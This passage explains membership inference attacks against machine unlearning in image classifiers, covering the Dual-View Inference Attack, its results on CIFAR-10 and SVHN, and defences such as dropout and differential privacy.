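| Defence | F1, deleted images | F1, all three groups | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Return only the predicted label | 42.8% | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| Dropout | 36.3% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 5$ | 35.2% | 34.6% | 49.8% |

Returning only labels leaves accuracy unchanged, but users no longer learn how certain the network is. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off randomly chosen neurons during training, here 95% of those in the affected layers. Dropout and differential privacy both have to be part of the original training, so neither can help a company that receives its first deletion request after training its network.

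Handling deletion requests in batches wouldn't hide the deleted people either, because each photograph's probability still drops. In the experiments, larger forget sets made the attack more accurate. Taking the old version offline prevents new queries, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has already saved its answers or downloaded its weights.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, turned the comparison against the people who stay. Their attacker asks for some data to be deleted, queries the network before and after, supposedly to check that the company complied, and uses the answers to identify retained examples. For each image the attacker calculates

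$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Retained images hardly change because both networks have memorised them, while predictions on unseen images shift more. After stretching the scale with $\ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$, the attacker compares Gaussians for training images and unseen images, as in LiRA, but uses the same two curves for every image.

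When a network was retrained without 5% of the data, the attack was right 91% to 94% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 82% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The same procedure using only the new network's probabilities was 8 to 13 points less accurate.

The CIFAR-10 figures may overstate the leak. Retraining lowered the ResNet-18's validation accuracy from 81% to 67%, far more than losing 5% of the data should. A drop that large changes many predictions on unseen images. On SVHN, accuracy fell by less than one point and the attack still worked, so the leak seems real.

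Xue and colleagues found the attack weaker after the three approximate methods they tried, which changed predictions on the retain set more than retraining did. They did not test SCRUB. Its min-steps keep predictions on the retain set close to the original model's but do not constrain predictions on unseen images, and the attack exploits this difference.

Differential privacy reduced the attack's accuracy after retraining to between 51% and 53%, practically random guessing, but lowered validation accuracy by 33 to 43 points. Stopping the original training early lowered accuracy less but also gave less protection. After only ten passes, the attack on the All-CNN network for CIFAR-10 was still right 81% of the time, and the network's accuracy was 64%.
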